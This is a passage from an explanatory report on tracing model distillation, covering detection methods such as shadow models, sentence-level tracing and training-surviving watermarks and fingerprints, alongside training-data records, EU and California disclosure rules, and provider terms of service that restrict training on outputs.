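On a single question, the best measure ranked a distilled model and an independent one correctly only about 67% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Over 500 questions the small differences added up, and the measure separated the two groups perfectly. But with 50 independent shadow models, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/51, or about 0.02. Reaching 0.001 would take about a thousand shadow models, which would be very expensive for a large model.

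Chen and Du also assume that the tester has questions from the suspect's training data, for instance from provider logs, and that the suspect's developer trained it in the same way as the shadow models. The test covers only two training histories, and a suspect that had learned from a third model's reasoning would fit neither. It might still look like the teacher's student because it writes out its reasoning in a similar way.

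### Tracing a single sentence

In the fever-medicine example, the parent's lawyers would care less about the student's general ancestry than about the sentence that gave the dose. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, offer a way to examine one sentence at a time. They take an answer from the distilled student and calculate the probability of each sentence under three models: the student as it is now, the student before distillation, and the teacher. Each sentence then falls into one of four categories:

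- **Teacher sentence:** much more probable under the teacher than under the original student.
- **Student sentence:** much more probable under the original student than under the teacher.
- **Boosted sentence:** about equally probable under both, but with a different probability, usually a higher one, after distillation.
- **Shared sentence:** about equally probable under all three.

If the faulty dose had an average probability per token of 0.6 under the current student, 0.5 under the teacher and 0.1 under the original student, it would count as a teacher sentence. If the probability were instead 0.2 under both the teacher and the original student, it would count as boosted. Distillation would then have strengthened a fault that the open-weight model already had, and responsibility would be harder to assign.

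Boosted sentences are common. Together with teacher sentences, they made up more than 70% of the sentences in the output of the distilled models that the researchers studied. In the smaller models, boosted sentences were more frequent in wrong answers than in right ones.

The method can show that the student resembles the teacher but cannot prove why, since the student may have learned the sentence from other data. The tester also needs to know which model was the teacher. The table compares this method with the other three.

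| Method | What the tester needs | Can it answer "none of these"? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-based detection | Probabilities from the student and an earlier version; text from each candidate, including any reasoning traces | Yes, but less reliably for teachers not used to set the threshold |
| SCOUT | Text from the student and each candidate | Yes |
| Shadow models | Questions from the suspect's training data; the teacher's reasoning; the suspect's token probabilities or next-token choices; enough computing power to train the shadow models | It tests one teacher and can find no evidence of distillation |
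| Sentence-level tracing | In practice, the weights of the teacher and of the student before and after distillation | No, it assumes a known teacher |

### Watermarks that survive training

An upstream developer can make its model easier to trace by adding a watermark to the model's text, a statistical pattern that the developer can recognise later. Some watermarks are radioactive, meaning they leave a detectable trace in models trained on the marked text.

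Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe a watermark from Meta based on a secret preference among tokens. Before each new token, a secret key and the previous few tokens determine a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1 for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. The model then writes the token with the highest value of

$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the token's ordinary probability. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and their secret numbers are 0.9 and 0.4. Their values are 0.81 and 0.16, so the token with the higher number wins. If the token with 0.4 had a probability of 0.9 and the other only 0.1, the values would be about 0.36 and 0.35, and the more probable token would just win. Averaged over all possible keys, each token still wins as often as its ordinary probability says it should, so the watermark does not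 favour any word in general. TextSeal alternates between two keys so that the same prompt can produce different answers.

Anyone with the keys can check a text for the pattern. In the version with one key, each token gets a score of $-\ln(1-R)$, where $R$ is its secret number. The score averages 1 in ordinary text and more in watermarked text, because watermarking tends to choose tokens with high numbers.

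A student trained on enough watermarked text weakly picks up the same preference. Suppose its tokens score 1.01 on average instead of 1. Over 400 tokens, the preference would add only 4 points to the total, while chance typically shifts it by about 20. Over two million independent tokens, the preference would add 20,000 points, while chance typically shifts the total by only about 1,400. A significance test turns this excess into a p-value, the probability of a total at least this high if the student had never learned the preference.

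Sander and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model on 2,352 watermarked reasoning traces from a larger model. They then fed the traces back to the student and recorded which token it ranked first at each position. The test for the watermark gave a p-value of about $10^{-84}$, or $10^{-110}$ when they gave more weight to positions where the choice of token was less certain. Two other watermarks, including one that Google uses in Gemini, also passed to students. The watermark did not make the traces less useful for training. The student's score on a mathematics test rose from 64.5% to 79.9% after training on watermarked traces, and to 75.5% after training on unmarked ones.

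Such tiny p-values are meaningful only if the test counts each piece of evidence once. When a short sequence of tokens reappears in a trace, the student may copy what followed it the first time, which is not evidence of how the student was trained. The researchers therefore scored only the first appearance of each sequence in a trace. They also counted each combination of preceding tokens and prediction only once across all traces, because repeats get the same score.

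This test needs the student's next-token predictions and, in the researchers' version, the text the student trained on. All of the student's fine-tuning data was watermarked. A commercial developer would probably mix in other data, which would weaken the signal.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, designed a watermark that the upstream developer can detect in the student's ordinary text. It works in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The developer secretly picks a list of tokens and three experts, then trains those experts to make the listed tokens more likely. To check a text, it runs the text through its own model to find where the three experts would have been active. It then tests whether listed tokens follow those positions more often than they should.

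The researchers used 40,000 watermarked texts to train a Llama student, which has no experts of its own. The detector flagged 79.2% of the student's texts, compared with 1.4% for a control student trained on text from the same teacher without the watermark. With a second teacher, the figures were 81.1% and 1.3%. The watermark lowered the teachers' benchmark accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points across the eight models tested, but it also made their text 14% less predictable by a standard measure.

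A model can also carry a fingerprint, a distinctive behaviour that its owner trains into it. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced PROSE, a method that puts the fingerprint in the meaning of sentences. The owner trains the model to end its answers on one subject, such as mathematics, with sentences that follow private patterns. One pattern might be to explain how a calculation leads to its result, in any words and with any numbers.

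To test a suspect, the owner asks it 100 new questions on that subject and counts the answers that fit a pattern. In models without the fingerprint, the researchers put the rate of accidental matches at no more than 2.95%. They wanted at most one false accusation in a thousand, which gives a threshold of

$$100 \times 0.0295 + \sqrt{\tfrac{100}{2}\ln 1000} \approx 21.5$$

or 22 after rounding up. When only 5% of a student's 1,000 training examples were about mathematics, 57 of its 100 answers matched. Five other fingerprinting methods failed to pass to students at all. But with no mathematics in the training data, PROSE failed too, so an owner that had marked only mathematical answers could not trace a student trained on its model's code.

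A developer can weaken many watermarks, fingerprints and other signs of a teacher by trying to remove them, so a negative test result does not prove that a model didn't learn from that teacher.

### How much one flagged text proves

A detector that flags 79.2% of students' texts and only 1.4% of other models' texts sounds almost conclusive. How much one flagged text proves, however, also depends on how likely the accusation was beforehand. Suppose that 1% of all models learned from the watermarked teacher, and that someone tests one text from each of 10,000 models. The 100 real students produce about 79 flagged texts. The other 9,900 models produce about 139. Only 79 of the 218 flagged texts, or 36%, therefore come from real students:

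$$\frac{0.792 \times 0.01}{0.792 \times 0.01 + 0.014 \times 0.99} \approx 0.36$$

One flagged text is useful evidence because it raises the probability that the model is a student from 1% to 36%, but the model is still probably not a student. If provider logs had already raised the probability to 50%, the same text would raise it to about 98%.

Testing more texts from the same model adds less certainty than it would if each text were independent evidence. If they were independent, two flagged texts would raise the probability from 1% to 97%. But texts from one model share its vocabulary, its habits and much of its training data, so if a model's natural style happens to trigger the detector once, it will probably do so again.

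Suppose that one in every 100 innocent models has a style that triggers the detector in 80% of its texts, while the others trigger it in 0.6% of theirs. The average for innocent models is still 1.4%. After hundreds of texts from every model, the detector would have flagged the 100 real students and 99 innocent models that look just like them. A flagged model would have about a 50% chance of being a student, and testing more texts would not change that.

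te Lintelo and colleagues did not report such a group of models, but their controls could easily have missed one, because they all started from the same Llama model. The threshold for PROSE has the same weakness. It holds for an innocent model only if that model's own rate of accidental matches is below 2.95%, and one that naturally ended 30% of its answers in a matching way would usually fail the test.

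To measure the risk of a false accusation, a tester therefore needs many unrelated innocent models, not just many texts. This is why the p-value in the shadow-model test depends on the number of shadow models rather than the number of questions, although those models shared a base model and so were not fully unrelated. With watermarks like TextSeal's, the tester could also score the same texts with thousands of random keys. There is no reason to expect an innocent model's style to produce a higher score with the real key than with the random ones.

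### Indirect inheritance

Even a correct match between a student and a teacher does not show that the student's developer ever used the teacher. Public datasets already contain many models' outputs, and developers use other models to write, rewrite, filter and score their data. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced these links through the public documents for four well-documented model releases and found 1,060 cases in which one model or dataset had contributed to another, in chains of up to eight steps. For example, the fine-tuning data for DR Tulu, a research model, goes back to Claude Sonnet 3.7 through another project, ScholarQA. The models' own developers had not known about some of the links. The true number is probably higher, because the count includes only documented links.

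A student may also have learned from another student. When Rawat and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the most likely teachers appeared to be DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview. Both of these Chinese models may carry traces of OpenAI's o1, which is also a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS, so the result may not mean that OpenAI distilled them. Because o1's reasoning is hidden, the test could not use it and may have picked o1's students instead of o1 itself. The researchers also had no suitable earlier version for comparison, so they used GPT-2 XL, a far older OpenAI model.

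Mixed data causes similar confusion. If one model writes an answer and a second rewrites it before a student trains on it, Rawat and colleagues do not know which model their method would name. A student can also have several teachers. Jang and colleagues found signs of both GPT-4o and Claude in Dream-7B, whose training data is known to include answers from both.

A watermark gives stronger evidence of where a text came from, but not of how it reached the student model. Anthropic says SenseTime bought Claude conversations. If these had carried a watermark, a test might have found it in SenseTime's model. The result would have looked the same if SenseTime had opened thousands of fraudulent accounts, or used a public dataset without knowing that Claude had written part of it.

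## Records and disclosure of model-generated training data

Testing a finished model may suggest which other model it learned from, but only the downstream developer's records can show which replies the developer used for training, how it got them, and which version of its model it trained on them. These details are easy to record during data collection but hard to reconstruct a year later.

### What a record needs to contain

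Suppose the developer in the fever-medicine example had kept a record of the 50,000 replies it bought. The entries below are invented.

| Entry | Batch 7: children's health questions |
|---|---|
| Teacher and version | Model T, version of 2 March 2026 |
| Dates of requests | 9 to 11 April 2026 |
| Prompts | 50,000 questions saved in full, with the system prompt "Answer briefly and confidently" |
| Access route | Paid account in the developer's own name, with the provider's request number saved beside each reply |
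| Terms in force | Provider's terms of 15 January 2026, copy saved; no written permission to train on output |
| Filters | Removed 1,900 empty or unfinished replies, saved separately |
| Grader and instructions | Model G, version of 20 February 2026, scored replies from 1 to 5 for being "clear and direct"; 6,100 replies below 3 dropped; all scores saved |
| Training run | Run 31, starting from open-weight model W; 42,000 replies from this batch among 60,000 examples; two passes; random seed saved |
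| Released as | Health assistant 1.4 |

The record includes the version date because providers update models without renaming them. It includes the system prompt because a prompt alone can give a teacher a trait, as in the owl experiments. The access route helps verify which model was the teacher. Anthropic says that Moonshot answered some customers' requests with Claude's replies, so a developer that bought answers from Kimi at the time may have trained on Claude's replies without knowing it. The request numbers let the upstream developer find the same exchanges in its logs and confirm them without relying on the downstream developer's account.

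The developer should also keep the replies it rejects. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, describe a filter rule that had looked safe because it rarely rejected clean text. The rule accounted for about half of all rejections, and when they read 41 passages it had rejected, 37 were usable. In the health example, a filter against long replies could remove exactly those teacher replies that began with a question about which product the parent had.

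### Using the record when a flaw appears

When the pharmacy chain reports the overdose, the developer can use the record as follows:

1. Ask both the health assistant and model W the dosing question in many wordings. If W gives the same dangerous answer, the fault is at least partly older than the batch.
2. Search the batch for answers about doses, and count how many give a figure without asking about the product.
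3. Compare the grader's scores for those answers with its scores for answers that asked first.
4. Repeat run 31 from the same starting weights without the faulty reply, then without any dosing answers, then without the whole batch, each time filling the gap with other data.
5. List every other model that trained on the batch.

The repeated runs distinguish between explanations that looked identical from outside. If removing the single reply removes the fault, the student had copied a figure. If the fault disappears only when the whole batch is removed, the student had probably learned a habit spread through thousands of answers, including ones a pharmacist would have approved. Each version needs several runs with different seeds, because two students trained on the same data can differ by chance. This is affordable for a small fine-tuned model, but the developer of a leading model might have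 to run a smaller trial.

In this case, the record would also be evidence against the developer that kept it. The developer asked for brief, confident answers in its system prompt and told the grader to reward directness. Without those two entries, the teacher would seem to have supplied the habit without the developer's prompting.

### An audit of one model's data

Kumaresan and two colleagues carried out a real audit on a smaller scale. In October 2026 they released Agaram 2.5B, a Tamil and English model with about 2.5 billion parameters. Their rule allowed frontier models (they list Claude, Codex, GPT and Gemini) to plan the work, write code and write the user's side of training conversations, but not the assistant's replies, which a model learns to imitate. Open-weight models wrote most of those replies.

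The team audited the fine-tuning data behind an earlier version, which it had opened to the public for four days, and found text from frontier models in two places. Codex had written the user's side of 1,056 conversations after another generator of Tamil questions failed, which the rule allowed. Codex had also later edited 317 assistant replies, but none of them had entered the training data.

The other case broke the rule. A set of 122 questions and answers taught the model its name and who made it, and 37 lines of the set, including some of the answers, came from an editing session with Claude. The set appeared eight times in the training data, filling 976 rows.

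Deleting rows from a dataset does not change a model that has already trained on them. The team trained the released version from its base model instead of continuing from the earlier version, and left out all 122 pairs. It kept 1,043 of the Codex conversations, but the model learned only from the last reply in each, which an open-weight model had written.

But the rule covered only fine-tuning, and the base model had already trained on frontier models' text. The last stage of its main training included a Tamil translation of Alpaca, whose 51,699 rows derive from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and 93,932 rows of Tamil Orca, which contains text from GPT-4 and Gemini. Together they made up about 15% of the documents in that stage's instruction data. The team had selected public datasets by licence, regardless of who or what had written them. The team also used Kimi K3's grades of replies to choose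 between versions. That is a much weaker influence than training on a grader's scores, but a search for frontier-model text would not find it.

Alpaca also shows why a record should include the terms for every step in a dataset's history. The Tamil translation is licensed under GPL-3.0, which permits commercial use. The original Stanford data is licensed for non-commercial use only, and its creators ask that models trained on it be used for research. A developer that checked only the translation's licence would miss both conditions.

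Kumaresan and colleagues found a similar problem with two tools that had turned scanned books into text. One tool's licence treats a model trained substantially on its output as a derivative of the tool. The other's terms restrict training on its output without written permission. Text from the two tools made up 0.27% of the tokens in the main stage of training and 0.89% in the last. The team asked both companies for permission on 10 October. One replied without granting it, and the other had not replied by 26 October. The team released the model under a licence that permits commercial use, with a notice listing the material whose terms differ. It is seeking legal review.

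### What the EU requires

Kumaresan and colleagues published all this by choice, and the law requires far less. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including an open-source one, to publish a summary of the model's training content. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

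Companies publicly summarize their training data using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Section 2.5 covers synthetic data used to train a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model", for example through "model distillation" or "model alignment" (such as "AI feedback through reinforcement learning"). A company must state whether it used AI-generated synthetic data that it created itself or had created on its behalf. If so, it must name the general-purpose AI models that generated the data if they are "available on the market", and link to those models' summaries if it can. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, a general description is enough.

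A developer that collects training data from a competitor's commercial model must therefore publicly name that model, whether or not the competitor gave permission. The mention of AI feedback suggests that the developer must also name any competitor's model it uses as a grader.

But a developer can learn from a competitor's model without having to name it. Public datasets belong in another section of the form, where the developer names the large ones and describes the rest in general terms. A developer that trained on Alpaca could therefore list it without mentioning OpenAI. Private datasets from a vendor also go in a different section, unless the vendor created the data on the developer's behalf. In that section, the developer has to name a dataset only if its use is publicly known. If SenseTime's purchase of Claude conversations fell under these rules, a general description might be enough.

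Section 2.5 also leaves out the use of AI models "to clean or enrich data". Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges with Claude to clean up reasoning traces, so the section might not cover those exchanges. It might also not cover the use of a competitor's model to select training examples, although experiments have shown that selection alone can pass a trait from one model to another.

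The form also requires a company that has modified someone else's general-purpose model to name the original. This could show a downstream developer whether its student and teacher models share a base, which matters because hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same starting weights. However, the duty applies only when the changes are large enough to make the company responsible for a new general-purpose model, so it might not cover a small fine-tuned model like the health assistant.

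### What California requires

California's AB 2013 covers some developers that the EU rules may miss. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law has required developers since 1 January 2026 to post a summary of their training data before they offer Californians a generative AI system or a substantial update to one. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial update if it materially changes the system's performance. The law covers releases since the start of 2022 and makes no general exception for small companies or open-weight models.

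One of the summary's 12 topics is synthetic data. In the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's wording, a developer must disclose whether its system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". The developer may choose to explain the purpose, and this item does not require it to name the model that produced the data.

The item may not cover all distillation. The text of the law in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* defines synthetic data generation as a process that creates artificial data from "seed data". Alpaca's examples, which were generated from a small set written by people, fit this definition well. A teacher model's replies to 50,000 health questions fit it less well, and a grader's scores hardly fit at all. The summary must also identify the sources or owners of the datasets. A court might read this as including a competitor's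 model, but the law does not expressly say so.

The table compares both public summaries with the record for batch 7.

| Entry in the record | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Name, if the model is on the market and the developer created or commissioned the data | Not expressly required |
| Dates | Latest collection date for the training data as a whole | Collection period and first use of the datasets |
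| Prompts | Not required | Not required |
| Access route and terms | Not required for synthetic data | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
| Filters | Measures against illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data |
| Grader | Name, on the most natural reading; no instructions | Not expressly required |
| Training run | The model versions that the summary covers | Not required |

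AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI, a legislative committee identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block it temporarily. An appeals court heard the company's appeal on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

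### What developers disclose

Compliance with the EU rules was poor at first. Developers have since published more summaries of their training data, but the quality of the summaries has improved less. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). Days after enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin reported the results of its own search in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AIAL, 2026). The lab found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, and complained of unclear language, including in the answers about synthetic data.

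By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that, in AIAL's view, should have had one. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had published summaries, as MiniMax had earlier. Alibaba and Moonshot, whose models are central to the distillation dispute, still had not published any. The lab also cites a press report that the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules, is investigating compliance.

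AIAL grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received C and D+, and DeepSeek-V4 received D+ on both measures. Two small models from the developer Pleias received A+ on both. These grades are the lab's judgements, not legal findings, but they suggest that a good summary doesn't require a large company's resources.

Some accurate disclosures reveal little about a model's origin. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI states that GPT-5.5 is not a modification or fine-tuned version of an earlier model. That statement is about the model's weights, so GPT-5.5 could still have been trained on text from earlier models, as OpenAI suggested in its account of the goblins. Google's description of Gemini 3 Pro's training data, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, mentions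 "AI-generated synthetic data" but does not name the model that generated it.

DeepSeek has been more specific about its own models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on openness, quotes the company as saying R1 reused fine-tuning data from V3. DeepSeek also says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. Even if this is accurate, web pages can contain other models' answers, and the statement doesn't cover V3's later fine-tuning. Developers have an obvious reason to be more open about training on their own models' outputs than on a competitor's.

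### Secrecy, admissions and confidential audits

xAI argues that its datasets are valuable because competitors do not know about them. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also says that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. California replies that it requires only high-level facts about a product, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The law firm behind Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law has no exemption for trade secrets, so forced disclosure could amount to the state taking property.

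The secrecy argument is stronger for some parts of a record than for others. Prompts, filters and grader instructions can take months to develop, and a competitor could copy them in a day. The name of a teacher model reveals much less. The Commission made a similar distinction by requiring the names of models but not the exact mix of data.

A developer that broke a competitor's terms has another reason to hide the name of the teacher model. An honest entry in the EU form would be evidence that the competitor's outputs entered training, something upstream developers have mostly had to infer. The privilege against self-incrimination is unlikely to help a company, since US law gives it only to individuals. But a frank answer could prompt a lawsuit straight away, and the only risk in giving a vague one is that a regulator will pursue it. A developer might even keep fewer records, so that a court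 in an injury case could order it to hand over less.

A duty to keep records and show them only to a regulator would weaken this incentive. The AI Act already imposes a version of this duty by requiring developers of most general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, including the origin of their training data, and give it to the AI Office on request. This does little to help a competitor or an injured person who cannot see the documents.

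An independent auditor could check whether one developer had trained on replies from another's model without showing either company the other's files. The upstream developer would give the auditor the replies it suspected a competitor of using, and the downstream developer would provide its batch records and training data. The auditor would report only how many replies matched and which training runs had used them. It would need the full texts, because a search for exact copies would miss replies that the downstream developer had edited or translated. If the upstream model had served as a grader, the auditor would have to compare request numbers and scores, since the training data might contain none of the grader's text.

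The downstream developer could still delete a batch before the auditor arrived. To make this harder, the developer could give the auditor a checksum of its complete list of training data at the time of training. A checksum is a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file. Kumaresan and colleagues already publish checksums for some of their model files so that users can verify downloads. A checksum would expose later changes to the list, but not a batch that the developer had left off from the start. To find an omitted batch, the auditor would need evidence from outside the company, such as provider logs or a watermark in the finished model.

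## Terms of service and model licences

If the health developer had kept a copy of the terms in force, as in the record for batch 7, it could check whether training on the replies had broken them. Some upstream developers forbid only the training of competing models, one forbids its business customers to train any AI system on its outputs, and others allow distillation outright.

### What upstream developers forbid

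In its May 2025 agreement with business customers, OpenAI barred them from using output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, with two exceptions. Customers could train a model that mainly sorts or labels data, such as a spam filter, if they did not distribute or sell it. They could also fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's services. Both exceptions date back at least to OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023). OpenAI introduced a newer business agreement on 1 January 2026. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users from the same date, contain the ban without either exception.

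Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers to use the service to build a competing product or service, including by training competing models, or to support anyone else's attempt to do so. The ban is broader than OpenAI's because it also covers competing products that are not models. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the full sentence on its page *Anthropic Commercial Terms* and lists 17 June 2025 as the date this version took effect.

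The 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibits using the services it covers to develop models that compete with them. It names two tools for software developers, the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, as examples of those services.

The strictest terms come from xAI, which now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses, dated 27 October, forbid customers to train any AI system on output unless their order form allows it. SpaceXSI's acceptable use policy (2026) also forbids all users to distil outputs or help anyone develop a competing model.

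### Licences for open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models rely on a licence instead of an account agreement. Meta's licence for Llama 2, released in July 2023, barred people from using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. Meta kept this ban for Llama 3 in April 2024 but dropped it three months later with Llama 3.1, whose largest version was well suited to teaching smaller models. The Llama 3.1 licence allows developers to train other models on Llama's output, but if they distribute such a model, they must begin its name with "Llama" and display "Built with Llama". Meta kept these conditions for Llama 4 in April 2025. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need a separate licence, so Meta's largest rivals do not automatically get permission to train on Llama's output.

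DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, and said people could distil it. DeepSeek's terms of use from the same month let customers train other models on the outputs of its online service. DeepSeek has been less careful with Meta's naming rule. It fine-tuned one of its models from Llama and called it DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

Open weights do not always come with permission to train other models on the outputs. In its licence for Grok 2, xAI bars people from using the outputs to train any general-purpose or large language model, except when they fine-tune xAI's own models. Google's terms for Gemma 3 allow distillation but treat the student model as a derivative of Gemma, so its developer must pass on Google's restrictions on use.

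| Upstream developer and terms | Models that users may not train on outputs | Exceptions or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, businesses, May 2025 | Competing models | Classifiers that the customer does not distribute; OpenAI's own models |
| OpenAI, individuals, January 2026 | Competing models | None |
| Anthropic, businesses, June 2025 | Competing models | Anthropic's express approval |
| Google, Gemini API, 2025 | Models that compete with the service | None in the clause |
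| SpaceXSI, businesses, October 2026 | Any AI system | Permission in the order form |
| xAI, Grok 2 licence | Any general-purpose or large language model | xAI's own models |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | None | "Llama" at the start of the model's name; separate licence for the largest companies |
| DeepSeek, R1 licence and terms of use, January 2025 | None | None |

### The clauses in five cases

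Suppose the health developer trained on answers it bought through its own account. If SpaceXSI was the provider, this breaks the terms whether or not the two companies compete. If OpenAI was the provider, a breach depends on whether the health assistant competes with an OpenAI product. OpenAI would have a good argument that it does, because its list of services, which ConductAtlas (2026) quotes, includes ChatGPT for Clinicians, and parents can put the same questions to ChatGPT itself. Google's argument would be weaker because a pharmacy's assistant does not replace a tool for building software.

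Scores count as output even if the developer uses the other company's model only as a grader, because OpenAI defined output as whatever its services produce from a customer's input. Rewarding a competing student model with those scores therefore falls under the ban. However, the exception for classifiers seems to permit a developer to train a private scoring model on OpenAI's scores, and the developer could then use that model to train a commercial assistant. The wording would support either OpenAI's objection that its output had helped to develop a competitor or the customer's reply that it trained only the private model on output and never distributed that model.

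If pharmacists wrote the answers and the developer asked the model only to flag wrong doses, OpenAI's ban on using output to *develop* a competitor would probably apply, since removing bad examples is part of development. SpaceXSI's business terms forbid using output to *train* a model, so they probably don't cover this case, because the training data contains no output. SpaceXSI's acceptable use policy does cover development, but only of competing products, so a business that does not compete with SpaceXSI could probably use Grok to check its data, although it could not train on Grok's answers.

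A developer that downloads a public dataset of outputs does not agree to the provider's terms by doing so, even if whoever collected the outputs broke those terms. A developer with its own OpenAI account might also be free to use the dataset, because OpenAI barred customers from certain uses of their own output, and the same agreement stated that responses generated for other users do not count as the customer's output. The dataset's licence may still impose conditions, as Alpaca's does.

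Developers that train on web pages containing another model's outputs are even further from the original agreement, but the website may have its own terms. *X ban using its content or API* (Vidonne, 2025) describes X's developer terms, which prohibit training a foundation model on X's content. That would include posts written by a chatbot. SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) place Grokipedia, the company's AI-written encyclopedia, under the Grok 2 licence. A developer that had agreed to that licence would break it by copying Grokipedia to train a general-purpose model, although some pages may also carry a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse.

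### What a contract claim needs

An upstream developer that sues for breach of contract has to show that the defendant agreed to the terms. Customers who click "I agree" have clearly done so. OpenAI and SpaceXSI also treat use of their services as agreement, but US courts usually require evidence that the user had clear notice of the terms and did something to accept them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to hold a shopper to terms available only through a link at the bottom of the page. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California found that Meta's terms did not bar a data company from collecting public pages while logged out. Both rulings help a developer that trained on web pages, but they do little for one that opened thousands of accounts and accepted the terms each time.

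The upstream developer also has to identify who agreed to the terms. A company cannot avoid a contract just because its employee opened the account under a false name, since people acting for a company can bind it without naming the company. But the upstream developer must prove the account's connection to the company, with the kind of payment and network evidence that Anthropic describes. If the requests came through a reseller, the reseller may be the only party to the contract.

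Proving breach of a training clause requires evidence that the outputs were used in training, which logs rarely provide. The upstream developer may find it easier to prove breach of a different clause. OpenAI also barred customers from trading access keys, getting round usage limits and using the service outside supported countries, all of which can leave traces in its logs. Anthropic forbids even an attempt to train a competing model, so it could rely on evidence of the customer's purpose. If SpaceXSI suspects a breach of its acceptable use policy, the customer must cooperate with an investigation and provide relevant logs and records on reasonable request. This could give SpaceXSI access to training records that outsiders normally cannot see.

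SpaceXSI's other terms could make its case harder to win. It normally deletes business customers' exchanges within 30 days, though it may keep what it needs to investigate a suspected violation. Customers can also choose a setting under which it deletes each exchange within an hour and keeps no copy for any purpose. If a downstream developer chose this setting, SpaceXSI would have no text to compare with a suspected student. SpaceXSI must also sue within two years and a day of the breach, even if it discovers the breach later.

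Loss is harder to prove than breach. The upstream developer was paid for the answers, so it has to show what the breach cost it, such as revenue from customers who moved to the student model. That requires evidence that the outputs improved the student and that the improvement won those customers. The public accusations don't include evidence that the outputs improved the student.

Finally, the upstream developer needs a court or arbitrator with power over the defendant. Most of OpenAI's customers outside Europe agree to arbitration in California, and SpaceXSI's business customers agree to litigate in Wichita County, Texas. A Chinese company with no American assets could ignore a US judgment, and a Chinese court might not enforce it. Arbitration may give OpenAI an advantage, because China and the United States have both joined the New York Convention, a treaty that obliges their courts to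 enforce foreign arbitration awards with limited exceptions.

### Why outsiders are usually not bound

A contract normally binds only the parties that made it, a rule known as privity. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors. Any vendor that had agreed to Anthropic's terms may have broken them by supporting SenseTime's attempt to train a competing model, but buying the records did not make SenseTime a party to those terms.

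Upstream developers try to extend their terms to their customers' users. SpaceXSI requires business customers to impose terms on their users that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as its own terms do. A user who breaks those terms breaks an agreement with the customer, and SpaceXSI states that it has no direct contract with that user. SpaceXSI can require the customer to suspend the user and can hold the customer responsible for what the user did.

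The upstream developer may also be able to sue an outsider for interference with a contract. The developer would have to show that the outsider knew about the contract and deliberately caused someone to break it. A company that commissioned thousands of fraudulent accounts would be much easier to sue on this basis than one that downloaded a popular dataset.

### From suspension to damages

A developer can suspend an account quickly and without going to court. OpenAI's terms allow suspension whenever a customer violates the agreement, and SpaceXSI can also block individual outputs without notice if it reasonably suspects a violation. Suspension stops the account from receiving new answers but does not affect a model already trained on earlier ones.

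OpenAI can ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop doing something, against unauthorised use or abuse of its services without going through arbitration. This probably does not include an order to stop selling a finished student model, because the model can run without further use of OpenAI's services. The May 2025 agreement did not require a customer to delete a model trained in breach of it.

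OpenAI and SpaceXSI limit damages in almost opposite ways. Suppose a customer paid $5,000 for answers over the past year and used them to train a competitor that cost the upstream developer $2 million in profits. OpenAI's agreement allowed it to claim lost profits for this kind of breach but capped the total at the $5,000 the customer had paid. SpaceXSI lifts its cap when a customer breaks the acceptable use policy, but generally excludes lost profits. Neither limit applies if the customer's misconduct was wilful. A developer that can prove fake accounts or deliberate concealment could therefore recover far more than one that can prove only training.

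No upstream developer was publicly known to have enforced a ban on distillation through a lawsuit in 2026. However, arbitration is usually private, so OpenAI could have brought a claim against a customer without the public knowing.

### Does copyright law override the clauses?

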